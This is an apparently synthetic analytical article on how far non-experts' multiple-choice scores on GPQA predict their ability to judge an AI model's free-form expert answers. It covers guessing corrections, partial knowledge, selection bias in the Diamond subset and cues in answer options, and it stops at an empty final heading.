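# Multiple-choice accuracy as a measure of how well raters judge open-ended expert answers

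## What non-expert scores on expert questions are taken to show

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which a person picks the right option from a list. Schools and licensing boards have long used it to measure what candidates know. AI safety researchers also use it as evidence of how well people could judge the written answers of an AI model that knows more than they do. They give hard science questions to non-experts, meaning skilled people who work outside the question's field, and find that they pick the right option about a third of the time. People who judge a model's answers are called raters. They read each answer and decide whether it is right or good, often to produce training data. Picking one option out of four and judging a page of argument both draw on knowledge of the subject, but they are different tasks, and a score on the first is evidence about the second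 only if several other conditions hold.

### What raters' judgements are for

Preference training means training a model on human judgements of its answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the usual procedure. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every response a number, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its responses earn high numbers. If the two responses have the numbers a and b, the standard assumption is that a rater prefers the first with probability

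1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose one response is right and the other wrong. If raters choose at random, they prefer each half the time, so this formula gives a fitted difference of zero between a and b, and the pair provides no training signal. If raters prefer the wrong response 70% of the time, perhaps because it reads better, the fitted difference is about 0.85 in its favour, and training then makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Hiring more raters with the same weakness makes this estimate more precise without correcting it.

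Developers work this way because judging is usually easier than writing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to the observation that people can often recognise good output even when nobody can write down a formula for success. The same paper cites a review of major papers on preference training, most of which gave no figures on agreement between raters. That omission may not matter much for questions of taste. But when a question has a right answer, the rater's judgement serves as evidence about a fact, which is one of the roles that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes, and the rater's expertise then matters a great deal.

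Scalable oversight refers to methods for helping people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, attribute the need for such methods to the longer and more complex output of each new generation of models, and to the risk that human feedback may become unreliable once models surpass the people supervising them. Proposed methods include AI critics that point out flaws and debates between two models in front of a human judge, but these remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. Experiments on these methods need questions whose answers experts can vouch for but the people playing the overseer cannot easily find on their own.

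### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues created GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) to fit that description. It consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) restate the main results in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Experts, who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

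The designers had raters in mind from the start. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes them as saying that the difficulty of the questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". The non-expert with a search engine stands in for a future human supervisor, and an experimenter can check the non-expert's verdicts against the expert's reference answer, which is known to be correct.

Current models correctly answer nearly all of the questions in Diamond, a subset of 198 that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is closed to new models because scores have saturated. The human figures describe the wider set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' scores on Diamond. A rater who accepted every answer from a model with GPT-6 Astra's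 score would be right about 96% of the time on these questions and would catch none of the errors.

### One question in two forms

The invented question below is easier to follow than most GPQA questions and shows how different the two tasks are. A test-taker sees it in this form:

A chemist mixes 40 nM enzyme with 150 µM substrate. The enzyme works at half its top speed when the substrate is at 50 µM (its Michaelis constant, Km). An inhibitor competes with the substrate for the same site and binds the enzyme reversibly, one molecule to one, with a dissociation constant (Ki) of 2 nM. What total concentration of inhibitor halves the initial rate?

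- (A) 2 nM
- (B) 8 nM
- (C) 22 nM
- (D) 28 nM

A rater might instead see the question without the options, followed by this free-form answer:

> The inhibitor and the substrate compete for one site, so the more substrate there is, the more inhibitor it takes to have the same effect. For a competitive inhibitor, the Cheng–Prusoff relation gives the concentration that halves the rate as Ki × (1 + [S]/Km). Here Ki is 2 nM and [S]/Km is 150/50 = 3, so the concentration is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 nM. The rate equation gives the same result. Without inhibitor, the enzyme runs at 150/(50 + 150) = 75% of its top speed. With 8 nM of inhibitor, the apparent Km rises by a factor of 1 + 8/2 = 5, to 250 µM, and the rate falls to 150/(250 + 150) = 37.5% of top speed, which is half of 75%. The chemist therefore needs a total inhibitor concentration of 8 nM.

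The answer is wrong, although the Cheng–Prusoff relation is real, a web search will confirm it, and the arithmetic is correct. The relation gives the concentration of free inhibitor, which approximates the total only when the enzyme is so dilute that the bound inhibitor is negligible. Here the enzyme is at 40 nM. Halving the rate means blocking half of it, which takes up 20 nM of inhibitor, and another 8 nM must remain free to maintain the equilibrium. The total is 28 nM, option D. An enzymologist would probably notice the error at once, since 8 nM of inhibitor cannot block 20 nM of enzyme.

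A non-expert could go wrong on either form, but in different ways. A test-taker who works out 8 nM finds it among the options and may stop there, or may notice that two of the four values exceed 20 and wonder why the question gives the enzyme's concentration. The rater doesn't get that hint. Instead, the rater sees a named formula, a worked calculation and a check that comes out exactly, all of which make a wrong conclusion more convincing. But the rater can also inspect a line of reasoning, which the four options don't provide.

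Something close to this pairing exists for real questions. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paired each of 191 Diamond questions with two step-by-step solutions, one correct and one arguing for a wrong option. GPT-4 drafted both, and experts, most of them with doctorates, checked and revised them. Under the instructions, the flawed solutions had to contain errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. Recchia and colleagues then measured how well language models told the correct solutions from the flawed ones. They did not test non-expert people on the solutions, so the dataset could be used to compare the two forms in humans but includes no results for that comparison.

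### From the score to the rater

Getting from "non-experts score 34% on GPQA" to a statement about raters takes four steps:

1. The score shows what the rater knows or can find out.
2. Choosing among four options predicts whether the rater would accept a right answer, and reject a wrong one, when each is shown alone.
3. Judging a short answer predicts judging a long explanation.
4. The questions that fit the multiple-choice format represent the questions that raters face.

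The inference is partly reasonable, because a person who cannot find the answer in half an hour with full access to the web probably lacks the knowledge needed to spot a subtle error. When finding the answer and faulting the explanation require the same knowledge, a low score is evidence that the rater would judge explanations poorly. In the invented question, both tasks depend on knowing that a tightly bound inhibitor is used up as it binds.

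Researchers sometimes assume a link between unaided accuracy and the ability to judge answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, test ways of helping weak language model judges on GPQA and two other expert question sets. They assume that a judge's unaided accuracy rises with its capability, so that the score can stand for capability, which is the first step of the inference. They also assume that a judge choosing between a right and a wrong answer never gets worse as capability rises, and that a judge with no capability picks correctly half the time. This second assumption does not specify how much, if at all, judging improves with capability, so a score of 34% does not translate into any particular rate of correct verdicts. It also covers only choices between two answers where one is guaranteed to be right.

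Raters often have no guarantee that any answer they see is correct. In preference training, both responses may be wrong. Once a model is in use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with nothing to compare it with. A test-taker never has to make this accept-or-reject judgement, and one who doubts all four options can still score a point by picking the least doubtful.

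*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) connects the two tasks with a formal model of a judge who has no reference answer, privately works out a solution, and rates a proposed answer by whether the two agree. With k possible answers, the model predicts that the judge's verdicts fall to chance as the judge's own accuracy approaches 1/k, which is 25% for four options. To apply a simple version to the GPQA figures, suppose a non-expert solves 34% of the questions, accepts an answer only when it matches their own pick, and spreads wrong picks evenly over the three wrong options. They would accept 34% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. An expert who solves 65% would accept 65% of right answers and about 12% of wrong ones. If raters worked like this, their multiple-choice accuracy would be nearly enough to calculate how well they judge answers.

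The model covers only judges who rely on their own conclusion, without a rubric or outside evidence. A rater judging a free-form answer may have no conclusion to compare it with, because there are no options to pick from and many raters would not attempt the problem before reading the answer. They would have to rely on something else, such as whether the reasoning is coherent, whether the formulas match online sources, or how confident the writing sounds.

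The third step could fail in either direction. An explanation may teach a rater who could never have produced a solution enough to find the line where it goes wrong, in which case the multiple-choice score understates what the rater can do. But an explanation can also persuade a rater of a wrong answer, and then the score overstates what the rater can do, because the test gave no arguments for its wrong options. The work on GPQA Diamond Plus, as Recchia and colleagues call their paired solutions, offers a small hint that arguing for an option differs from merely listing it. In 19 cases the team changed the answer options, most often because the experts felt unable to build an adequate deceptive argument for the original ones. A wrong option can look plausible in a list of four and still be hard to defend over several paragraphs. In most cases, though, the experts wrote a flawed solution without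 changing the options.

The fourth step concerns the questions rather than the rater. A multiple-choice question needs one answer that experts agree on, short enough to print as an option, and distractors that are definitely wrong. Much of what raters judge lacks these properties. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research tasks that are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, such as working out what a set of experimental results implies for a model's safety, and holds that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks. The obstacle is partly practical, since researchers can score a rater only where they already have a trustworthy answer. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets for realistic oversight tasks and kept eight. They required reference labels that were at least 90% accurate, and one common reason for dropping a dataset was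 an answer format that did not fit all their test conditions. These requirements are reasonable for measuring raters, but they skew the evidence towards questions with a settled answer, and a question such as whether a research plan is sound may not have one.

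## Guessing, elimination and what a score of 34% can mean

Random picking on four-option questions earns about 25%. This is the guessing floor, and the non-experts' 34% on GPQA sits only nine points above it. Testing researchers have a standard way to turn such a score into an estimate of knowledge, the correction for guessing, which Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace to 1924. It assumes that people either know an answer or pick blindly among all the options. If a rater knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, one guess in m succeeds, and the expected score p is

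p = k + (1 − k)/m.

Solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m),

which for four options simplifies to (4p − 1)/3. A score of 34% then means that k is 12%. On 100 questions, such a non-expert knows 12 answers and guesses at the other 88. About 22 of the guesses succeed, so luck accounts for nearly two-thirds of the correct picks. The experts' 65% becomes 53%, and their adjusted 74% becomes 65%. On raw scores the experts did about twice as well as the non-experts. After the correction they know more than four times as much.

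AI researchers use the same formula to compare question formats. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, applies it because its questions vary in the number of options. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, applies it so that blind guessing averages zero in every format. Neither use depends on k being the share of answers a person knows. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, calls "correction" a misnomer because corrected scores do not approximate what people would score if they could not guess. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulate medical exams with the same equation and warn against reading k as a percentage of knowledge or a measure of competence. They note that their model leaves out partial knowledge and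 informed guessing.

### Partial knowledge

Partial knowledge is knowledge that rules out some options without settling on one. A rater who knows none of the answers but can always rule out one distractor, or wrong option, and guesses among the remaining three will score 33.3% on average, almost the same as the non-experts' 34%. After the correction for guessing, this rater would wrongly appear to know 11% of the answers.

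A mixture of knowledge, elimination and guessing can also produce an expected score of 34%. Suppose that out of 100 four-option questions a rater knows 4 answers, can rule out two distractors on 12 questions and one on 36, and has no idea about the other 48. The expected number of correct picks is 4 + 6 + 12 + 12 = 34.

A sample question in Inspect's *GPQA*, part of an evaluation toolkit from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how far a little knowledge can go. It asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly tell two short-lived quantum states apart. The full solution uses the uncertainty principle to work out how blurred each energy level is. But anyone who knows that a bigger gap is easier to resolve can simply pick the biggest, since if a smaller one were enough, the biggest would be too. The shortcut needs the list. A rater who saw one of the smaller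 values alone, with a paragraph defending it, would have to work out the blurring or trust the paragraph. (Some options also give themselves away to people with no knowledge of the subject at all, which is a separate problem.)

### Misconceptions

The correction also fails in the other direction, when people do worse than chance on questions they can't answer. Gapminder (2017), a Swedish foundation, commissioned polls in fourteen rich countries with twelve three-option questions about the state of the world. Random picking would get 4 right on average. The public averaged 2.2, which gives a k of about −22%. About 15% of respondents missed all twelve, compared with fewer than 1% expected from random picking. Skilled scientists with half an hour per question differ from online poll respondents, but a wrong belief can lower their scores in the same way.

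Whether a wrong belief leads to a wrong answer depends on the options. Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, gives the example of a student who thinks that 1 is a prime number and is asked how many primes there are below 20. The student counts nine. If 9 is among the options, the student picks it and is wrong. If the options are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the student sees that 9 is missing, rules out the absurd values and correctly picks 8. The invented enzyme question is like Han's first version because the tempting answer, 8 nM, is among the options.

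A misled rater can also score 34%. A rater who knows 20 answers out of 100, falls for an attractive distractor on 24 questions and guesses blindly at the other 56 gets 20 + 14 = 34 right on average. So the 12% from the formula is a ceiling on what the rater knows only if misconceptions never push the rater below chance. If they can, a score of 34% fits any k from zero to 34%. The experts' score of 65% is more informative. Even someone who narrows every unknown question to two options gets only half of those right, so reaching 65% requires knowing at least 30% of the answers outright.

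These raters would differ greatly in how useful they are for judging a model's answers. The table assumes that each rater sees one answer at a time, can recall the same knowledge without the list of options, and sees each of the three distractors equally often.

| Rater | Multiple-choice score | Right answers the rater can confirm | Wrong answers the rater can rule out | Right answers the rater rejects |
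|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 12%, guesses the rest | 34% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Always rules out one distractor | 33% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixture of knowledge and elimination | 34% | 4% | 24% | 0% |
| Knows 20%, misled on 24% | 34% | 20% | 36% | 24% |

The rater who knows no answers can rule out 33% of the wrong ones, nearly three times as many as the rater who knows 12% of the answers. That advantage could easily shrink with a capable model, because people tend to rule out the least plausible option and the model's mistakes are more likely to be plausible. If the model never gave the answer this rater can rule out, the 33% would fall to zero.

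### How test designers deal with guessing

Test designers have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their methods would tell these raters apart. Item response theory models the chance of a correct answer from the properties of both the person and the question. Its three-parameter model, as Han sets it out, has the form

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people. (Han's version includes a scaling constant, which a absorbs here.) The guessing parameter, c, is the score that the least able people approach. The equation has the same shape as the correction for guessing, with a curve in place of k, but the data determine c for each question instead of fixing it at 25%. Estimates of c often come out below chance, as Frederic Lord found in 1974, probably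 because weak test-takers choose attractive wrong options.

In a study of raters, a low c would identify questions whose distractors mislead people, and a model's wrong answers might be most persuasive on those same questions. But c is hard to estimate reliably. *The 3PL model (3PLM)*, a textbook chapter, notes that guessing parameters often have large standard errors, and Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, prove that the data cannot determine the parameters if all questions distinguish equally well between people of different ability. Han would avoid estimating c by fixing it at chance and treating elimination as part of solving the problem. That is reasonable for an exam, where the options are always there, but for raters it would count skill at using a list of options as part of their ability.

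People also differ in how they guess. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* (2026) adds a guessing tendency for each person, separate from ability, and its model recovers the parameters better than the standard model. But the paper tested the model on data simulated with these differences built in, so the result provides little evidence of how much real people vary.

The usual penalty on a four-option test is a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. Applying this penalty to GPQA after the fact would add no information. If people answer every question, 34 right and 66 wrong give 34 − 22 = 12 points out of 100, the same as the corrected score. Pink and colleagues found that exactly the same simulated students passed under three scoring rules, two of them with penalties, once the pass marks matched.

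A penalty for wrong answers can help only if people know about it beforehand and may decline to answer. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes the Dutch progress test for medical students, which offers an "I don't know" option and deducts between a quarter of a point and a full point for a wrong answer, depending on the number of options. A summary from the Paris School of Economics reports that penalties reduce the error from guessing because people skip more questions. Penalties also put cautious people at a disadvantage, but *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* still favours a fairly high penalty, based on simulations.

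A "don't know" option would show how often raters recognise that they can't answer a question. A rater who abstains on 88 questions and gets the other 12 right could supply training data without errors, while one with the same knowledge who answers all 100 would supply 66 errors. However, abstaining doesn't prove that a rater knows nothing about the question. Frary cites studies in which people did better than chance when they went back to questions they had skipped.

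The most direct way to measure partial knowledge is to have test-takers mark every option they think could be right. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) did this with medical students in Leuven, in real exams with five options per question (*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*). Students left more than one option open on 15–19% of questions on average, most often two. They had studied the material, so non-experts on GPQA would presumably do this far more often. With this format, a researcher could tell whether a score of 34% came from knowing a few answers or from ruling out one option on each question.

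Confidence ratings give similar information. If raters judge their own chances well, the one who knows 12 answers will report 100% confidence on those and 25% on the rest, while the one who always rules out a distractor will report 33% throughout. The misled rater will be confident and wrong on 24 questions, which an accuracy score cannot show. The ratings are useful only if confidence tracks accuracy, which researchers would have to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check on language models, using a set of 2,500 hard academic questions. The models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy exceeded 70 percentage points for every model tested.

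### Sampling error near the floor

Even if the correction's assumptions held, the result would still be subject to chance. With one independent answer to each of GPQA's 448 questions, a score of 34% would have a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 38%. The correction increases every difference by a third, so the interval for k runs from about 6% to 18%. More answers per question would narrow it, but by less than the number of answers suggests, because answers from the same person or to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

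The group's score is therefore clearly above what blind guessing would produce, but it is much harder to tell whether an individual rater's score is. On 20 questions, someone who guesses blindly has about a 21% chance of getting at least 7 (35%) right. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 34% scorer from a blind guesser at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 150 questions, which would take one rater 75 hours at half an hour each.

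Coarser distinctions require fewer questions. In five-option simulations by Pink and colleagues, 17 questions were enough to give a 95% chance of correctly classifying a student with a k of 25% as below a 50% cutoff. For a student with a k of 45%, it took 402. A test of moderate length can show that someone is far from expert level, but it can't reliably rank non-experts who all score in the thirties. A developer who used those scores to choose raters among them would mostly be selecting for luck.

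### Why Diamond cannot measure non-experts

Developers usually report their models' scores on the Diamond subset, which, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues, includes only questions that both expert validators got right and most non-experts got wrong. This rule removed the questions that non-experts did well on, so their accuracy on the rest is bound to be low.

A small model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose three non-experts answer each question, all with the same independent chance p of being right, and the organisers keep a question only if at most one of the three gets it right. The accuracy of those same answers on the questions that remain is

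p / (1 + 2p).

Non-experts with a true accuracy of 34% would appear to score 20%, which is below chance. Those with a true accuracy of 50% would appear to score 25%, and those with 65%, the accuracy of GPQA's experts, would appear to score 28%. No group could appear to score above a third, however much its members knew. The rule also raises the experts' apparent score, since they had to be right for a question to stay, so it exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

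Question selection also affected Gapminder's poll, though to a lesser extent. The foundation asked a thirteenth question, about climate experts' forecasts, but left it out of the main result because 87% of respondents got it right. Including it would raise the average score from 18% to about 24%, still below the 33% expected from chance. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues rejected any submitted question that leading language models could already answer, which partly explains those models' low scores at release.

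Testing new non-experts would remove part of the distortion. In the small model, where every question is equally hard, a fresh group would score 34% on the selected questions, because the first group failed them only through bad luck. Real questions differ in difficulty, and the selection rule also favours those with misleading distractors, so a fresh group would probably score between the first group's result on Diamond and its result on the wider set. That score would fairly measure how non-experts do on Diamond, but not on expert questions in general. Even the 34% from the wider set comes from questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine.

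Diamond is still useful for oversight experiments, but experimenters who want to know how much an AI assistant or a debate improves raters' judgement have to measure unaided accuracy with new raters. If they took the baseline from the answers used to select the questions, raters would seem to improve even if the help did nothing.

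## Clues in the answer options

A person who knows nothing about a subject can sometimes find the right answer from the wording of the options. Testing researchers call this skill test-wiseness. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* (Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues, 2016) uses a definition from the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American body that writes exams for doctors. The definition covers flaws that help some students answer correctly "based on their test-taking skills alone". Unlike partial knowledge, test-wiseness doesn't help a rater judge a free-form answer, because there are no options to read.

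### Common cues

The table gives an example of each of the best-known cues. The first five come from *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* (Al-Faris, Alorainy and colleagues, 2010), a guide for medical teachers. The last comes from *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in question sets used to test AI models.

| Cue | Example | Test-wise reasoning |
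|---|---|---|
| Longest option | How to treat a toddler whose toes turn in: three brief treatments or referrals, and one full sentence about reassuring the parents | The writer added detail to make the right answer safe, so pick the sentence |
| Grammatical mismatch | The easiest way to keep up with medical news "is": books, journals, guidelines, the internet, newspapers | Only "the internet" is singular |
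| Mutually exclusive options | A blood test will show: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, normal blood sugar, low calcium, alkalosis | One of the first three must be true, so ignore the other two |
| Absolute terms | Clots in the lung "always" come from the leg | Few things in medicine always happen, so reject it |
| Repeated key word | A patient experiences the world as "unreal", and one option is "derealization" | Pick the option that echoes the question |
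| Odd one out | Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine, a soda can | Only one is a drink, so pick it |

Many of these cues arise because teachers write the right answer more carefully than the distractors. They qualify the right answer so that nobody can dispute it, or they check that it follows grammatically from the question and forget to check the distractors.

Some cues contradict each other. Al-Faris and colleagues also describe convergence, where the right answer is the option that shares the most elements with the others. Their example asks what kind of immunity the oral polio vaccine produces. Of the five options, three include "active", three include "artificial" and four include "acquired", and the right answer is the one that combines all three words. Convergence occurs when a writer makes distractors by changing parts of the right answer. Someone who picked the odd one out would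 get that question wrong, so a test-wise person also has to judge which rule applies. A writer can prevent convergence by using each element equally often. In the invented enzyme question, the options are 2, 8, 22 and 28 nM. Each is a free concentration of 2 or 8 nM, with or without the 20 nM of bound inhibitor, so each element appears twice.

### How common the flaws are and how much they matter

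Flaws of this kind are common even in exams that decide careers. Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, five doctors with experience in writing test questions, checked 1,143 five-option questions from the exam that gives Spanish medical graduates access to specialist training. In 2009, 30% of the questions had a flaw that rewarded test-wiseness, compared with 20% in 2012 and 2013. Uneven placement of the right answer disappeared after 2009, and the share of questions with options that differed conspicuously in form fell from 10% to 4%. Implausible distractors remained in 10–15% of questions. Review can reduce such flaws further. *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality* reports that, among medical exam questions checked by an assessment committee, the share with test-wiseness flaws fell from 21% in 2009 to 7% in 2011.

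A flaw can be common without helping students guess the answer. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, Rush, Rankin and White (2016) examined 1,682 multiple-choice questions from a year of veterinary exams at Kansas State University. They found grammatical clues in 15.4% of the questions, absolute terms in 5.9% and mutually exclusive distractors in 3.6%. The longest option was correct in 20.6%. Nearly all the questions had four or five options, so the correct answer would be the longest about 23% of the time by chance. Unless the reviewers flagged only conspicuous cases, a student who always picked the longest option would have done slightly worse than one who guessed at random.

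In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018) measured how such clues affect scores. They wrote pairs of five-option questions with the same content, one version with a flaw and one without, and gave them to 263 medical students in a mock exam. Each student saw only one version of a question. Making the right answer the longest raised the average score from 62% to 66%. Implausible distractors raised it from 47% to 51%, and eponyms (terms named after a person) that hinted at the right answer raised it from 63% to 71%. A pair of matching options, which should have narrowed the choice to two, had no significant effect. The study tested ten flaws with about ten pairs of questions each, and of these three gains only the one for eponyms would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

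A cue can only help on questions that a person would otherwise miss. On Pham and colleagues' figures, the three helpful cues eliminated 8% to 22% of the errors that students made on the clean versions. If the same rates held for a non-expert who scores 30% on clean questions, the cues would add 6 to 16 points on flawed questions, or 1 to 3 points on an exam with such flaws in a fifth of its questions. This estimate is rough because medical students may spot cues in medical options that an outsider would miss. A gain of 1 to 3 points would matter little on an exam where most people score 80%, but it would matter more on GPQA, where non-experts scored only nine points above what guessing would give.

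*Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* (Vij, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) examined 691 questions from an online bank for dentistry students. It found almost no correlation between how unusual the right option's length was and how well the question separated stronger students from weaker ones (−0.066, with a confidence interval that included zero). This is reassuring about using the questions to rank students, but it doesn't show that length left scores unchanged, because a cue that helped everyone equally would raise scores without affecting the separation. Students also got 82.5% right on average, which left little room for a cue to help, and the measure of separation was unstable with so few students per question.

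### Answering without the question

Researchers can look for cues without naming them in advance by hiding the question and testing whether a model can still pick the right option. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on lists of options with the right one marked, using a question set's own training set if it had one. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half. The model never saw a question, so any score above chance had to come from the options.

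The last column of the table shows the model's score corrected for guessing, which here is its gain over chance divided by the gap between chance and a perfect score.

| Question set | Chance | Score from options alone | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with more options) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
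| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Distractors written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten, which should have made guessing harder, yet the score from options alone rose slightly. On a version of MMLU in which a language model wrote both the questions and all the options, the small model reached 61%. Removing these clues is also difficult. GoldenSwag selected questions that models without special training found hard to answer from the options, but the fine-tuned model did better on it than on the original dataset.

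TruthfulQA has a similar history. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain that they first intended it for free-form answers and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another. The multiple-choice version put one right answer beside four or five wrong ones, some of them near-copies, so the odd one out was often correct. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden. Qwen3-4B's score of 83% was on the revised version, which offers one right and one wrong answer.

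These scores are lower bounds on the accuracy possible from the options alone. If one small model gets 39% on MMLU without the questions, a better model might score higher. With two options, the best possible accuracy without the question is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between pairs with the right answer first and pairs with it second. This distance is 0 if the two kinds of pair are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. A score of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 therefore means d is at least 0.66, apart from sampling error.

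But the scores don't show that anyone who sees the question uses this information. Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without fine-tuning, and 41% with it. A non-expert answering a set of expert questions hasn't been trained on that set. People do have habits from years of school exams, though, which may work on some questions and fail on others.

Success without the question doesn't always come from a defect either. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options and read samples of their written reasoning. Some of it relied on shallow cues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, discarded false statements or inferred the question. In *BenchMarker*'s example, a model could reason that plates, motor oil and medicine are hard to recycle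 and infer that the question is about recycling. On school science questions, a model's guess at the hidden question matched the real one 83% of the time when it then chose the correct answer and 9% when it chose a wrong one. A rater doesn't need to infer the question, but the knowledge used to infer it could help in judging a free-form answer.

Wording the options well can also remove the clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that models could not beat chance from the options alone on LEXam, a set of law exam questions, and attributes this to how the options are worded. Chandak and colleagues note that GPQA's designers took explicit measures against such shortcuts. SuperGPQA is a later attempt to expand GPQA with the help of language models, so its result does not carry over to GPQA. The small model's score on SuperGPQA matches the non-experts' 34% on GPQA only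 by coincidence.

### What a list of options adds to a web search

Even flawless options help a person with a search engine, because they supply four things to search for. *1 Billion Pages = 1 Million Dollars?* (Lam, Pennock and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that played *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* this way. The simplest version searched for the question's words together with each option and chose the option with the most results. Counting results this way was enough to get about half the questions right. Versions that combined several searches and also checked how close the question's words were to the option on each page answered 72–76% of the full set of 635 questions correctly.

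This method compares result counts, so a rater who searches for a question with only one proposed answer learns little from getting 40,000 results. The rater could think up alternatives and search for those too, but finding plausible ones takes some knowledge of the subject. Developers of AI systems that look up documents before answering medical questions also have to decide whether to include the answer options in the search. The system in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) includes all four. *RGAR* (2025) leaves them out, on the grounds that real medical questions don't usually come with answer choices.

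How much searching helps depends on the question. In *Solving Not Answering*, Xiromeriti and Newton (2024) asked students from unrelated subjects to answer genetics questions using Google. An average of 73% correctly answered plain factual questions, chosen partly because outsiders could look them up. The average fell to 23% after the researchers rewrote the questions as problems with a missing step that required prior knowledge, replaced technical terms with everyday language where they could, and added more options. They warn that technical terms can point to the right answer, and advise writers who need such terms to keep them either in the scenario or in the options. GPQA's writers also aimed for questions that a search would not settle, so four search terms probably helped its non-experts much less than they helped the quiz program.

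Options also fix the unit, form and precision of the answer. In the Spanish exam, 50–57% of the questions could not be answered without looking at the options. These clues can help even when a question can be answered without the options, as in an MMLU-Pro question that Chandak and colleagues reproduce. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options are nonzero values between −4.8 and 5.0 J/K, and the tenth is 0, which is correct.

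A non-expert can find the formula for the entropy of an expanding gas online. The sample contains half a mole, so the change is

0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2 ≈ 2.88 J/K.

This is the entropy change for the gas alone. The gas takes in heat from its surroundings, whose entropy falls by the same 2.88 J/K, so the total change is zero.

The multiple-choice version gives the non-expert several chances to notice the mistake. No option equals 2.88. The nearest is 3.2, and rounding can't explain the difference because the options go to one decimal place. The option 0 suggests that two changes might cancel, and a search for "total entropy change" with "zero" and "reversible" should lead to the rule that a reversible process leaves total entropy unchanged. Someone who misses all this could still pick 0 because it is the only option without a unit.

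A rater who sees 2.88 J/K as a free-form answer gets none of these hints. The unit is right, the precision is reasonable, the arithmetic works, and a search confirms the formula. Only the word "total" in the question gives a reason for doubt. Gemma3-27B, a language model, gave this wrong answer when it saw the question without options. With the options, it calculated 2.88 again and chose 3.2 as the closest value instead of treating the mismatch as a sign of error.

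### Which way the clues move a score

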